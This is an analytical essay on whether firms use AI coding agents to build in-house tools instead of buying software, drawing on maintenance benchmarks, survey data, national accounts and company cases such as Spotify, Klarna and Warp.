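Firms have tried several times before to let staff make their own software. *One Prompt, Zero Engineers* (2025), by Vasquez, Zhang and Li of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes decades of tools that employees built with Lotus Notes, Excel macros and Access databases. Most became fragile prototypes that were hard to maintain. Low-code platforms followed in the 2010s and let people without technical training assemble simple programs, but these users got stuck on complicated logic and handed the work to engineers. Many of these projects had no documentation, handled permissions badly and failed within a year. The account contains no figures, and its writers invest in software companies, but it fits the movement back and forth between Excel and databases that Evans described.

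In the 1980s, vendors also promoted fourth-generation languages, which let people state what data a report should contain instead of programming each step. SQL, the query language in Archie, belongs to the same family. It became widely used, but mostly by professionals.

The general tools from these waves usually lasted, while the individual applications fell out of use or ended up with the IT department. Microsoft still maintains Excel, but a workbook often loses its only maintainer when its author leaves. When a department couldn't close its books without such a program, IT staff inherited it, though they hadn't written it and had no documentation.

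An agent-built tracker leaves the wholesaler with more to maintain than a workbook does. A workbook's formulas run on Excel, and Microsoft patches Excel and tries to keep old files working. The tracker is a complete program with its own log-in, server and borrowed components, and the wholesaler has to look after all of them. However, an agent may be able to repair the tracker when it breaks.

### Agents as maintainers

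The strongest evidence that AI can reduce upkeep comes from Spotify, whose engineers maintain software with an internal coding agent called Honk. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that teams had merged more than 1,500 of Honk's changes by November 2025, including upgrades that would otherwise have broken existing programs. By March 2026 they were merging 1,000 every ten days, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* describes a Java migration across all the company's backend services that took three days. Such migrations used to occupy hundreds of teams for weeks or months, but one engineer can now run one. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* reports that Honk also helped move thousands of users of old datasets to new versions, saving an estimated ten weeks of engineering work.

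Spotify gains so much because it makes similar changes thousands of times, using a system its engineers had already built for changing many programs at once. The wholesaler has one tracker, and each repair is different.

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He et al., 2026) tested AI coding agents on 203 real cases in which a new version of a component broke a program and a developer had to change the program's code. The best of ten combinations of model and software, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's command-line agent, solved 49.3 percent. Agents often corrected some of the affected files and missed others. Written guidance to read the migration instructions and search the whole program raised the best result to about 57 percent.

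The test didn't include routine upgrades that need no code changes, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, an upgrade that passes its checks can still fail. Luo and colleagues mention an automated one at Spotify in September 2026 that did so after release and affected listeners.

The wholesaler expects about 20 repairs a year, and each test in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is a chain of 20 consecutive requests. Cuadron and Gupta, of Amazon, built 280 of these chains from the histories of 140 open-source projects. An agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code as it stood after the previous request, and was never told whether its work was correct.

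The ten agents completed 95 percent of requests on average when they took them one at a time, but only 51 percent of chains of 20 requests. If each request had an independent 95 percent chance of success, about 36 percent of chains would have no failures (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The agents completed 39 percent of chains without a failure, and another 12 percent succeeded because a later request happened to repair an earlier mistake. Most mistakes were not repaired. An agent reported a request as finished once its own tests passed, and when the next request built on a mistake those tests had missed, it failed about twice as often.

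Models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, completed 39 percent of chains, and Opus 5.5, released in September, completed 67 percent. The requests were also much larger than a change to one supplier's email format, so the tracker's odds over a year should be better than these.

Both this benchmark and a smaller one suggest that the cause is undetected mistakes rather than bad style. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents each task twice, once on top of developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agents' own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. But two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed earlier tests. The gap disappeared when the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task wasn't already solved.

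Having a second agent check the work doesn't yet solve this. Models that Cuadron and Gupta asked to judge finished code were right 53 percent of the time. An outside message saying only "verification failed", followed by one repair attempt, raised the share of chains completed from 51 to 59 percent. Telling the agent which test had failed worked about as well as repeating that message for three rounds.

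The wholesaler can set up that check without a programmer. The manager could save a month of real delivery records with the correct dates, have the agent run the tracker on them after every change, and add an example whenever someone finds a wrong date.

### What still needs a named owner

Some faults produce no error message, so someone has to notice them before they can be fixed. If a supplier starts writing the month before the day, for example, the tracker will read 4 March as 3 April. The owner could catch such faults by comparing the tracker's list with the warehouse's record every Monday; otherwise, a customer may be the first to notice.

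The owner also has to decide what the tool should do. An agent can draft a rule for a supplier that starts splitting its deliveries, but only the wholesaler can decide whether an order is late when half of it has arrived. Similar decisions arise when the tracker needs access to more data, when a privacy rule changes and when staff ask for features. Upkeep includes refusing some features, because each one added is something a later change can break. In 23 to 43 percent of attempts at the 20-request chains, depending on the model, a later request broke something that had worked.

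People still make most of the changes to code written by agents, though their share is uncertain. Sawada and colleagues put it at 83 percent, but they counted a change as an agent's only if it came from an AI account, so a fix that an agent wrote and a person saved under their own name counted as human. Xia and Miller, who also looked for AI signatures in commits, attributed nearly half of the rewritten lines to agents.

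Retiring a tool is the easiest maintenance job to forget, because people don't complain about one that nobody uses. An abandoned tracker that can still read the order records is the kind of security risk that exposed other firms' data, and only someone who knows it exists can switch it off.

### Tools to throw away

A firm can avoid some of this work by not having its staff maintain the tool. A post by PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes a program that Claude wrote and still maintains. The post's author knows little about the code except that it is in Ruby, and estimates that the program saves 20 to 40 hours a week despite its mistakes. The post recommends building a rough version first, because failure costs almost nothing. If that version proves useful, the firm can keep it, pay someone to rewrite it, or buy a product, now with a much better idea of what it needs.

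Whether to rebuild or repair a tool depends on how much work a rebuild takes. Newman's spam page took less than an hour to make, so he could rebuild it twice a year and still save time. At $50 an hour, the tracker cost $7,200 to build and costs $1,200 a year to maintain, so rebuilding it would cost as much as six years of repairs.

However, most of the $7,200 paid for describing and checking the tracker. If the wholesaler keeps written rules and the saved month of deliveries, a rebuild might cost little more than the agent's $1,700. A small firm could then afford to follow Fowler's proposal to regenerate code from a written record, though someone would have to make sure the record included the factory dates.

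Disposable tools suit jobs where there are few users, the tool doesn't need to store its own records, and someone can check the results at a glance, such as comparing two price lists after a merger. The danger is that colleagues start to rely on the tool. The wholesaler could set the server to shut down after 90 days and make whoever asks for the tool back its owner.

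## What firms have bought and built so far

Evidence that firms are building a lot of software is not yet evidence that they are buying less. If the wholesaler builds a delivery tracker to replace one it was renting, the vendor loses income. If it wasn't renting one, a vendor might miss a sale but loses no existing income. And if nobody sells a tool that does the tracker's job, no vendor loses anything.

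### Purchases that managers say they skipped

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), weighting the answers by each country's share of the world economy. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because coding agents let it do the job in-house.

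McKinsey asked this question only of respondents whose organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function, nearly nine in ten of the sample. If none of the other organisations skipped a purchase for this reason, the share for the whole sample is about 28 percent.

Technology companies had the highest share, at 41 percent, followed by healthcare providers and insurers at 39 percent. The share was 29 percent in consumer goods and retail, probably the closest group to the wholesaler, and 17 percent in the public sector. Some of these groups are small. Only 47 people answered for healthcare, so its true share could be 14 points higher or lower, and it may rank second only by chance.

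An organisation could answer yes after skipping a single feature. If every organisation in the survey used 200 software products, and the 32 percent that said yes each skipped buying one more, the skipped purchases would equal about 0.16 percent of the products in use. The true figure could be much larger, because a company that skipped thirty products also counts once, but the survey has no data on spending.

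Among McKinsey's respondents who use AI in their own work, 72 percent were top executives or other senior managers. They would know that their company had turned down a vendor, but might not know whether anyone finished the replacement. McKinsey did not check the tools, and it has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on AI.

The survey classes 92 respondents as "high performers" because they credit AI with at least 5 percent of their organisation's operating profit and with significant value. Nearly half of them reported a skipped purchase, compared with 31 percent of the other 1,429 respondents. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 92 people. But high performers were also twice as likely to have scaled up coding agents across the organisation, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may give it more credit on every question.

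The accounting and consulting firm EY reported much higher figures in *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026), based on an online survey of 534 senior leaders in the United States in April and May. Among those whose organisations invest in AI, 87 percent said they had deployed or were piloting programmes to develop in-house software with AI. Seventy-six percent said off-the-shelf software no longer met their organisation's specific needs.

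The 87 percent includes pilots as well as finished programmes, and a firm can run a pilot without cancelling anything. In the same group, 72 percent said problems with in-house AI-built software were slowing progress, and the most common barriers included shadow IT, compliance and security. There is also reason to suspect that these leaders agreed too readily with the questions, since 98 percent of them reported a positive return on AI, while only 37 percent of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to it.

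### What builders say they replaced

McKeon reports that in Retool's survey of 817 people who build software at work, 35 percent said their teams had already replaced functionality of at least one SaaS tool with a custom build, and 78 percent expected to build more of their own tools in 2026.

The 817 people Retool surveyed were individual builders, including some of its customers, and several could have worked for the same company. Other accounts have made the result sound broader. The company's press release, Retool (2026), reported it as "35% of enterprises", and LeadDev's *Developers on the frontline of the SaaS replacement wave* (2026) described the 817 as Retool's customers. People content with the software their employer rents have little reason to be in such a sample, so 35 percent is probably too high for firms in general. Retool also ran the survey in late 2025, and agents have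 improved a great deal since.

A firm can replace some of a product's functions without cancelling the product. A sales team that dislikes Salesforce's weekly report might build its own and keep paying Salesforce for the underlying customer records. Builders most often marked workflow automation (35 percent) and internal administration tools (33 percent) as candidates for replacement. Customer-record systems and form builders together came to 25 percent. This fits the advice to rent core systems and build other tools around them.

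Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Malo and colleagues report that 18.6 percent of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house (about 2,480 people) said they were replacing a paid vendor. Far more of them make small scripts (77.3 percent) or tools for their own team. The percentages overlap because one person can build several kinds of software.

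The respondents volunteered, and nearly all of them work with code, so the survey misses people like the warehouse manager. It also counts replacements that programmers wrote by hand, which they could have done before agents existed. Without an earlier year for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 18.6 percent is due to AI.

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of developers who use AI for development said they mainly generate code in areas they know, while 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that people depend on. The lower share may help explain why replacing vendors' products is still a minority activity, since a replacement for a paid product needs much more operating than a small script.

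### How the figures fit together

The surveys differ in who answered and in what counted as a yes:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at organisations that use AI | The organisation declined at least one product or feature | 32% |
| McKeon | People who build software at work | The team replaced functionality of at least one SaaS tool | 35% |
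| Stack Overflow | Developers who build in-house | In-house software replaces a paid vendor | 18.6% |

Suppose five of a company's 20 programmers write a replacement for a subscription, and the company cancels it. All five could truthfully tell both Retool and Stack Overflow that they had replaced a vendor's product, so 25 percent of the programmers would be reporting the same cancelled subscription. Another five build a weekly report to use instead of the one in Salesforce, while the company keeps paying for Salesforce. They could tell Retool that they had replaced functionality of a SaaS tool, but they might not tell Stack Overflow that they were replacing a paid vendor. Retool would then record 50 percent and Stack Overflow 25 percent.

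A director of that company might still answer no to McKinsey's question, because it asked about "additional" products that a firm had decided not to buy. The director would answer yes if the company had collected quotes for a product it didn't yet have and then built a tool instead. But the programmers who built that tool might not tell Stack Overflow that they had replaced a vendor, because the company hadn't been using one.

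A firm with several developer teams is also more likely than a single team to replace a vendor. If each team has an independent 18.6 percent chance of doing so, a firm with two teams has a 34 percent chance that at least one will. This calculation leaves out firms with no developers, and teams at the same firm aren't independent, but it shows that the Stack Overflow result is compatible with McKinsey's higher figure for organisations.

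Together, the surveys are evidence that a sizeable minority of organisations have changed at least one purchase, but not that a third of firms have stopped buying software, as a reader might infer from the headlines.

### What the national accounts can miss

If firms were moving a lot of money from vendors to their own programmers, the US national accounts should eventually show it. So far, they show both forms of custom software losing share to packaged software. In-house software fell from 14.0 percent of private software investment in 2022 to 13.3 percent in 2025, according to Malo and colleagues, while packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent. The remainder, software that contractors write for one client, must have fallen from 39.7 to 37.1 percent.

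Investment in in-house software still grew in dollars, rising about 16 percent from $84.3 billion in 2022 to $97.4 billion in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). All software investment rose 15 percent over the same period, from $601.0 billion to $693.0 billion, according to the bureau's *Private fixed investment* (2025). The in-house share was therefore 14.0 percent in both years, so the decline in share must have come in 2025 or from later revisions to the data.

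This measure is limited because firms don't sell in-house software, so it has no market price. BEA instead adds up what it cost to produce. Statisticians estimate the pay of the people who do the work, then apply a markup to cover other costs such as equipment and supplies, according to Calderon and Rassier (2022), who used a similar method to value companies' data.

Suppose a firm pays ten programmers $120,000 each and they spend half their time on internal tools. Their pay for that work is $600,000, so with a markup of 50 percent (invented for this example), the estimate of the tools' value in the accounts would be $900,000. If agents let the same ten people write three times as many tools, the estimate is still $900,000. If instead the firm lays off four of them and the other six write twice as many tools as all ten did originally, the estimate falls by 40 percent, to $540,000, even though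 the firm's output has doubled.

An estimate that starts from programmers' pay might miss the wholesaler's tracker entirely, because it would leave out the fifty hours a warehouse manager spends with an agent. If the markup is a fixed share of pay, the estimate would also leave out rising bills for AI tokens.

Price increases can also distort the packaged share, because the shares are in current dollars. Tech Brew's *Is it really the end of SaaS as we know it?* (2026) cites Gartner research finding that companies often faced increases of 10 to 20 percent when they renewed contracts. Gartner expected enterprise software spending to grow by 15 percent this year, with much of the increase going to higher prices and AI infrastructure. If packaged software became 14 percent more expensive relative to other software, and every firm kept buying and building exactly what it did in 2022, the packaged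 share would rise from 46.3 to 49.6 percent. Higher prices could therefore account for the whole change, depending on how fast the cost of programmers rose over the same three years.

The series also ends too early to show much of the effect of coding agents. Malo and colleagues date the arrival of these agents to February 2025, so most of the period from 2022 to 2025 came before them. A shift that began this year can't show up in annual data until next year.

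The fall in contractors' share may matter more than the fall in the in-house share. Small firms that wanted custom software used to hire someone to write it, so AI agents might replace freelancers before they replace Salesforce. Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, had 21.9 percent fewer active buyers in its latest reported quarter than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue fell by 15.5 percent. Its management blamed AI for part of the weakness in easily automated work. The number of active clients at Upwork, a rival, fell by only 4.1 percent. Freelancers on both sites also do design, writing and much else, so these falls are only weak evidence about software.

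### Installs, revenue and share prices

Programmers have made more rivals to commercial products. New GitHub projects described by their creators as an "open source alternative" rose from 3.3 per 100,000 in 2022 to 11.9 in the latest twelve months. For the 12 commercial products they studied, Malo and colleagues found 575 possible open-source alternatives, a third of them newer than February 2025. They consider 575 an upper limit because they matched some using keyword rules.

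The researchers checked whether people use such rivals by counting installs through Homebrew, a free program that many Mac users, especially programmers, use to install other software. Notion, a product for shared notes and documents, had 6,140 installs in 2019 and 60,782 in 2026. AppFlowy, its open-source rival, had about 1,500, or 2.4 percent of Notion's 2026 figure. Installs of Postman, which programmers use to test how programs exchange data, rose from 63,350 to 139,258 over the same period.

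Postman has one strong open-source competitor, Bruno, which grew from almost nothing to 75,820 installs, or 54 percent of Postman's. That shows users will adopt a free alternative in large numbers. But Bruno is older than ChatGPT, and Postman grew as well, so Bruno may have attracted new users more than it took existing ones. Installs also don't measure payments, because some people install a commercial product and never subscribe, and a firm that cuts its accounts from 200 to 100 can leave the program on every laptop. A private tool such as the delivery tracker would never appear in Homebrew's counts.

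Large vendors' sales were still growing this summer. Salesforce reported quarterly revenue of $11 billion, its strongest quarter in four years, according to *Software isn't dying, it's being repriced* (2026) by the consultancy Columbus. American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, 1.7 percent below their peak in November 2022.

A vendor's revenue can grow while customers leave. If it raises prices by 10 percent and loses 5 percent of its user accounts, its revenue still grows by 4.5 percent. Renewal rates by product type would be more useful than total revenue, especially if vendors separated customers who left for a rival from those who left to use their own tool.

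Bill Vass, the chief technology officer of the consulting firm Booz Allen, told Tech Brew that AI agents would cut software vendors out of the market, but he had not seen companies cutting SaaS contracts. Leaders at Walmart and the data company LiveRamp said they were building more internal tools, and building them faster, but had not ended subscriptions either. The interviews took place soon after the fall in software shares that began in late January, and AI tools have improved since.

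Share prices could fall while revenue grew because they reflect the profits investors expect many years ahead. A standard formula values a company at next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the profit growth they expect. If they require 10 percent and expect growth of 5 percent, the company is worth 20 times next year's profit. If they lower their expected growth to 3 percent, it is worth 14.3 times that profit, so its shares fall by 29 percent even though it hasn't lost any customers.

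Investors can be wrong about the future, and current revenue can also be a poor guide to it. Stack Overflow received an average of 112,934 questions a month in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. The number had already fallen by 37 percent between 2017 and 2022, so AI isn't the whole explanation, but the later collapse took less than four years. Leaving a software vendor is harder than leaving Stack Overflow, because a firm has to move its data, while Stack Overflow's users could simply ask a chatbot instead.

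### Klarna and smaller firms that left vendors

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known firm to leave large vendors. In late 2024 it said it was shutting down several SaaS products, including Salesforce and the personnel-records system Workday, in favour of what LeadDev calls a more lightweight set of technology. LeadDev's article doesn't name any vendors that Klarna kept, and Klarna declined to be interviewed for it.

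Klarna's move away from Salesforce and Workday shows that a large company is willing to leave two of the biggest vendors. People often cite it as proof that AI lets companies write their own Salesforce, but Klarna made its announcement before coding agents arrived. The move also doesn't establish that Klarna wrote replacements for both, because a more lightweight set of technology can include other vendors' products.

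Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said on the 20VC podcast that moving data out of a vendor's software is one of the big difficulties, because the vendor stores it in its own structure. He thinks SaaS companies will face a real threat once that becomes easier. Felix Godbout, a consultant on computing infrastructure, says problems continue after the move. If nobody remembers to rebuild a form that someone made years ago deep inside the old system, the work that depended on it stops.

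Smaller companies have given more detail. Warp, which sells a development environment for programming with agents, had been paying GitBook to host its product documentation. During a company hackathon, staff built a replacement that matches Warp's brand and writes documentation automatically from new releases. Aloke Desai, its head of product engineering, says the replacement took about two days to build and needs little maintenance. Warp also moved its marketing site from a rented website builder to its own system so that agents could run tests on it.

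Zach Lloyd, Warp's chief executive, estimates that cancelled subscriptions save the company more than $10,000 a year. At $150 an hour, $10,000 pays for 67 hours of engineering, or about five and a half hours a month. If maintaining all the replacements takes longer than that, Warp loses money on them and has to justify them by their extra features. A documentation site is an easy case because its data are Warp's own text, errors are visible on the page, and Warp had already built a shared system for deployment and security. Warp also has a commercial interest in showing that agents work.

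The publisher 6AM City reports a far larger saving. It estimates that replacing its customer-record system with an AI-powered one of its own saves $100,000 a month. LeadDev doesn't report what the new system cost to build or run. But at the same $150 an hour, $100,000 would pay for 667 hours of work a month, or about four full-time engineers, so the system could be expensive to maintain and still save money.

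Companies can also drop vendors without building anything. Oleksii Antypov, who founded the German security start-up DmarcDkim.com, replaced about ten SaaS products in a year with open-source programs that he hosts himself. He did so because of rising prices and concern about where European companies' data are kept. Looking after the servers takes about one day a month. He leaves the upkeep of the programs to the open-source projects, because doing it himself would wipe out the savings. A count of cancelled subscriptions would include these products, even though he replaced none of them with custom software.

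AI can also lead firms to buy more software. A client of Launch Consulting ended up with more SaaS products than before because AI agents made it simpler and cheaper to set up and connect logging tools.

Firms that give up on a build rarely announce it. In one documented case, the start-up mentioned earlier replaced its project tracker with a colleague's AI-built version and was paying for a commercial product again by July 2026. In Retool's survey, 14 percent of builders had tried to make software with AI at work but had not got it into production. Lost priority or budget was among the main reasons, at 22 percent, and only about a third of the builders who got stuck still planned to deploy their applications. McKeon describes the successes at greater length. Harmonic, the start-up with 33 internal applications, had a tool that cost $20,000 a year and rebuilt it because the vendor's support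 was so slow. ClickUp, which sells productivity software, built six AI tools and cut its spending on automation software by $200,000 a year. Both firms built on or with Retool's platform, according to Retool, and the account doesn't give the costs of building.

### The records that would settle the question

None of the public data that Malo and colleagues assembled links a firm's home-made tool to a subscription the firm later cancelled or reduced. They argue that a decisive study would follow customers as they build, check and maintain a tool, and record what they buy afterwards.

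Payment records would be a good start for measuring whether firms cancel software subscriptions after building their own tools. A company that processes other firms' card payments or manages their subscriptions can see what each customer pays each vendor every month. Researchers would also need a list of the tools each firm had built, with the date of first use and the product each tool was meant to replace. They could then match every firm that built a tool with a similar firm that had not, much as Demirer and colleagues did with developers, and compare what happened to the subscription. They should follow both firms for at least three years, because a contract may not come up for renewal sooner and some firms go back to a vendor.

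Layoffs could distort the results of such a study. A firm that lays off a fifth of its staff will cancel accounts in every product, whether or not it has built its own software. Researchers could allow for this by also tracking payroll software, which few firms would write themselves. If payments for payroll and project management software fall equally, the cause is probably fewer employees.

The study could be moderate in size. Suppose firms normally cancel 10 percent of their subscriptions in a year, and firms that build tools cancel 12 percent (both figures are invented). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 subscriptions in each group. At 100 subscriptions per firm, that is 38 firms in each group. In practice they would need several times as many firms, because a single budget cut can end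 twenty subscriptions at once.

McKinsey asked about purchases that firms never made, which payment records can't show. To study those, researchers would need the requests that staff send to their purchasing department and a record of whether the firm then bought a product, built a tool or did nothing. Large companies often keep such a log. The wholesaler's only record might be an email from its director asking a vendor for a price.

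Even a careful comparison can't fully show that building a tool leads a firm to cancel a product, because a firm that is unhappy with the product is more likely to do both. A large company could test this by giving half of its departments, chosen at random, coding agents and an approved place to run their tools a year before the others. If those departments renewed fewer subscriptions, the agents would be the likely reason.

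Until someone runs such a study, Malo and colleagues propose two cruder checks. The first is whether repeated surveys show by 2028 that the share of in-house builders who are replacing a paid vendor has risen above 18.6 percent. The second is whether, by 2031, vendors of easily copied products are losing user accounts or revenue, or cutting prices, compared with vendors of other products. If agents keep improving and both measures stay flat, they say, the strong form of their warning is wrong.

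## Whether custom tools speed the use of AI in firms

Cheap custom software could change how quickly firms start using AI, even if no firm cancels a software subscription. The wholesaler, for instance, needs a program that connects a language model to its mailbox and order records before the model can update delivery dates from suppliers' emails.

Earlier general-purpose technologies, as economists call those with broad uses, left similar gaps. Evans points out that a company could give everyone a PC and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983 without making its invoice processing any more efficient. Somebody had to write or buy software for the job, and managers had to change the job to suit it. Microsoft gives the example of Amazon, which rebuilt its logistics, fulfilment and pricing systems before ordering toothpaste online became effortless. Unlike a spreadsheet or a web browser, a language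 model can write the missing software, which is a reason to expect AI to spread through firms faster.

### The investment that statistics miss

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why general-purpose technologies often look disappointing at first. Firms also have to make other investments, many of them in intangibles such as better procedures and trained employees, which national accounts measure poorly.

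Suppose a firm's 100 staff produce $10 million of output a year. If five of them spend a year only writing procedures, cleaning up records and teaching colleagues to work with AI, output drops to $9.5 million and measured productivity falls by 5 percent. But if their work is worth the $500,000 of output the firm gave up, true output is still $10 million.

The next year they return to their old jobs, and output reaches $10.2 million because the new procedures work. Measured productivity jumps by 7.4 percent. That overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is the return on an asset that statisticians did not record. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

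Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above its official level when they counted the intangible investments that went with computer hardware and software. That was 34 years after Evans's example of Lotus, so the hidden investment was much more than a brief start-up cost. The estimate is for computers, though, and doesn't directly show how large the equivalent will be for AI.

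National accounts are meant to count the code in this investment, but they mostly miss the redesigned work and the training. If agents make code nearly free, the counted part will shrink but the dip will remain.

### How much of the cost is code

Suppose, with invented figures, that the email reader would cost the wholesaler $30,000. The code costs $10,000. Data work costs $8,000, which includes finding out what each of the forty suppliers means by "delivery date" and correcting old order records. Working out new procedures, such as who checks a doubtful date and who tells the customer, costs $6,000, and training costs another $6,000.

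If the code becomes free, the project's cost falls from $30,000 to $20,000. At a benefit of $1,000 a month, it pays for itself in 20 months instead of 30, which is an improvement but doesn't fundamentally change the decision whether to build it.

How many more projects the wholesaler takes on depends on what else it might do with AI. If it has twelve ideas that would each cost $30,000, with benefits of $5,000, $10,000 and so on up to $60,000, six are worth more than they cost. If the code were free, each project would cost $20,000 and eight would be worth doing. If AI also halved the remaining costs, by interviewing staff about their data and drafting the training material, each would cost $10,000 and ten would be worth doing. Once code is nearly free, reducing these other costs therefore matters more than making code even cheaper.

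Nobody has measured what share of the work is code in different firms, and it must vary a lot. For Lequin's data team, which already had log-ins, servers and access rules, nearly all the work was code. Microsoft argues that most firms still have to build that foundation: a way to identify who is asking, rules about what they may see, a connection to the firm's data and a record of what AI agents did. Microsoft sells much of this, but the list is sensible. An agent can write a program that keeps the record, but someone in the firm has to decide who may see what.

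Training can also cost more than code. Microsoft put its product teams through a three-week programme in which learning to work with AI took priority over the feature they were building. If the wholesaler sent five people on a similar programme, it would take 600 hours of their time, or $18,000 at $30 an hour. That is more than the entire cost of the delivery tracker, even at the higher rate for skilled work. A small firm could get by with much less training, but then it might not redesign much.

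### Wide use and little profit

According to a Census Bureau survey, 25.0 percent of US business establishments now use AI, 2.3 points more than firms had predicted six months earlier (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI.

Other estimates are far higher, partly because some weight firms by employment. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees don't, 10 percent of firms use it, but 92 percent of employees work at a firm that does. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census survey from December 2025, which found that 18 percent of firms used AI, with an Atlanta Fed survey from a month earlier, which found an employment-weighted share of 78 percent. Weighting can't explain the whole gap, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the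 employment-weighted share at only 32 percent for about the same period.

Most of this use is shallow. The Census survey covers 15 business functions, such as finance and marketing, and 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of businesses with at least 10 employees that use AI rose from around 12 percent in late 2023 to around 35 percent, but the average number of AI technologies per adopting business rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6. A firm can start by opening a chatbot, without any custom software. Custom tools would matter more for deeper use, which has grown slowly.

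Profits have changed even less. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The share whose organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent, and 80 percent said AI had improved their own productivity. The 37 percent includes organisations with any gain, so it would have stayed flat even if those firms' gains had doubled.

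The J-curve would explain such a result. Accountants treat training and redesign as expenses, so a firm that does a lot of both reports a lower profit that year. But a technology that didn't pay would produce the same low profits, at least for a while. A more ordinary explanation is that an employee who finishes a report an hour earlier raises profit only if the firm sells more or pays for fewer hours. In the Census data, two-thirds of the firms that use AI use it only to help people with tasks, and AI-related job cuts occurred in only 2 percent of firms.

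Tinkoff and colleagues found one pattern that favours the J-curve. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers, the 6 percent of respondents who report large gains from AI, said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. The Census paper similarly found that firms with broader use of AI and more investment in their operations performed better commercially. In both cases, the successful firms may simply have had better managers and more money to spend on redesign. The share of high performers also hasn't grown in a year, although it should eventually grow if the J-curve is right.

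Following the same firms over time would help. McKinsey has 552 respondents who answered in both years, so it could check whether those who reported redesigning work in 2025 were more likely to report new profits in 2026. The Census Bureau can do something similar, since its new questions cover training, workflow adjustments and investment in new technology (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*).

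### Built and bought AI

Official statistics suggest that most firms that use AI still don't make their own AI tools. More of them should be doing so if cheap code were already speeding up the use of AI. In Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024), which uses data from 2021, 53 percent of EU firms that used AI had bought ready-made software, 38 percent used systems that outside suppliers had developed or modified, and 28 percent relied on work by their own employees. Firms could give more than one answer. The information and communication sector was the exception, with 55 percent of AI-using firms developing their own.

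These figures predate ChatGPT, but recent British ones are no higher. According to ONS data in Compare the Cloud's *Nearly half of AI-using retailers now deploy it for operations*, 5.9 percent of AI-using retailers and 14.9 percent of AI-using manufacturers had developed their own AI. Among the retailers, 41.3 percent had bought external software and 53.6 percent used free tools. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* also found little in-house development, except among firms that use machine learning.

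I doubt that such questions capture this kind of tool. The wholesaler's email reader would be a home-made program built around a rented model, so the director could reasonably say that the firm had not developed its own AI. McKinsey's figure has the opposite problem, because the 32 percent of respondents whose organisations built something instead of buying it may be describing tools that contain no AI.

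IDC's April survey of larger organisations counted AI agents by who supplied them. Seventy-four percent of the organisations had deployed an agent, and they expected the number of agent types in use to rise from 24 in March to 62 by 2027. The number of agents that firms assembled themselves grew slowest, which IDC attributes to the difficulty of coordinating an agent's steps and tools and to the skills this requires.

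That result is evidence against the idea that cheap code is already the main way AI enters large firms. But it doesn't cleanly separate custom from packaged software, because an agent that a customer configures in a vendor's visual builder, one of the two fastest-growing types, may follow rules specific to one firm. Counting agents also gives equal weight to one that answers holiday questions and one that handles every order.

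Success rates would be more useful than counts. Evans says roughly half of AI pilots work, which he considers normal for pilots, but his figure combines bought and built products. Even separate rates could mislead, because firms tend to buy tools for common jobs and build them for unusual ones. In a hypothetical case, 60 percent of projects succeed on common jobs and 30 percent on unusual ones, whether the firm builds or buys. If common jobs make up 80 percent of purchases and 20 percent of builds, 54 percent of purchases succeed but only 36 percent of builds do. A director comparing those rates could wrongly conclude that building made projects less likely to succeed. A fair comparison would be between firms that built and firms that bought tools for the same job.

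### When the agent does the job itself

A firm may not need a custom tool. Evans describes the possibility that people will ask a model to do the task instead of asking it to make a tool. The warehouse manager could give a general-purpose agent access to the mailbox and ask it every morning which orders will be late.

Using an agent directly is clearly better than building a tool for a question that comes up once a month, but it can cost much more for a daily job. Say suppliers send 100 emails a day of about 1,000 tokens each. A program that passes each email to the model separately uses 100,000 tokens, which cost 80 cents at Fable 5.2's list price for input. An agent that opens the emails one at a time in a single conversation uses about 5 million tokens, because it rereads the earlier emails each time it opens a new one. That costs $40 a day, or about $10,000 over 250 working days, before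 discounts. A sensible agent would avoid the rereading by building a tool itself, a short script that handles each email separately.

An agent that repeats a job from scratch may also do it inconsistently. On Monday it might allow for the supplier that sends factory dates, but on Tuesday it might not. Microsoft addresses this with what it calls a skill, a set of written directions that the agent follows each time it does a specific piece of work. The wholesaler's skill might include an instruction to add four days for that supplier. If the supplier changes its practice, the manager can edit that instruction without having to change a program.

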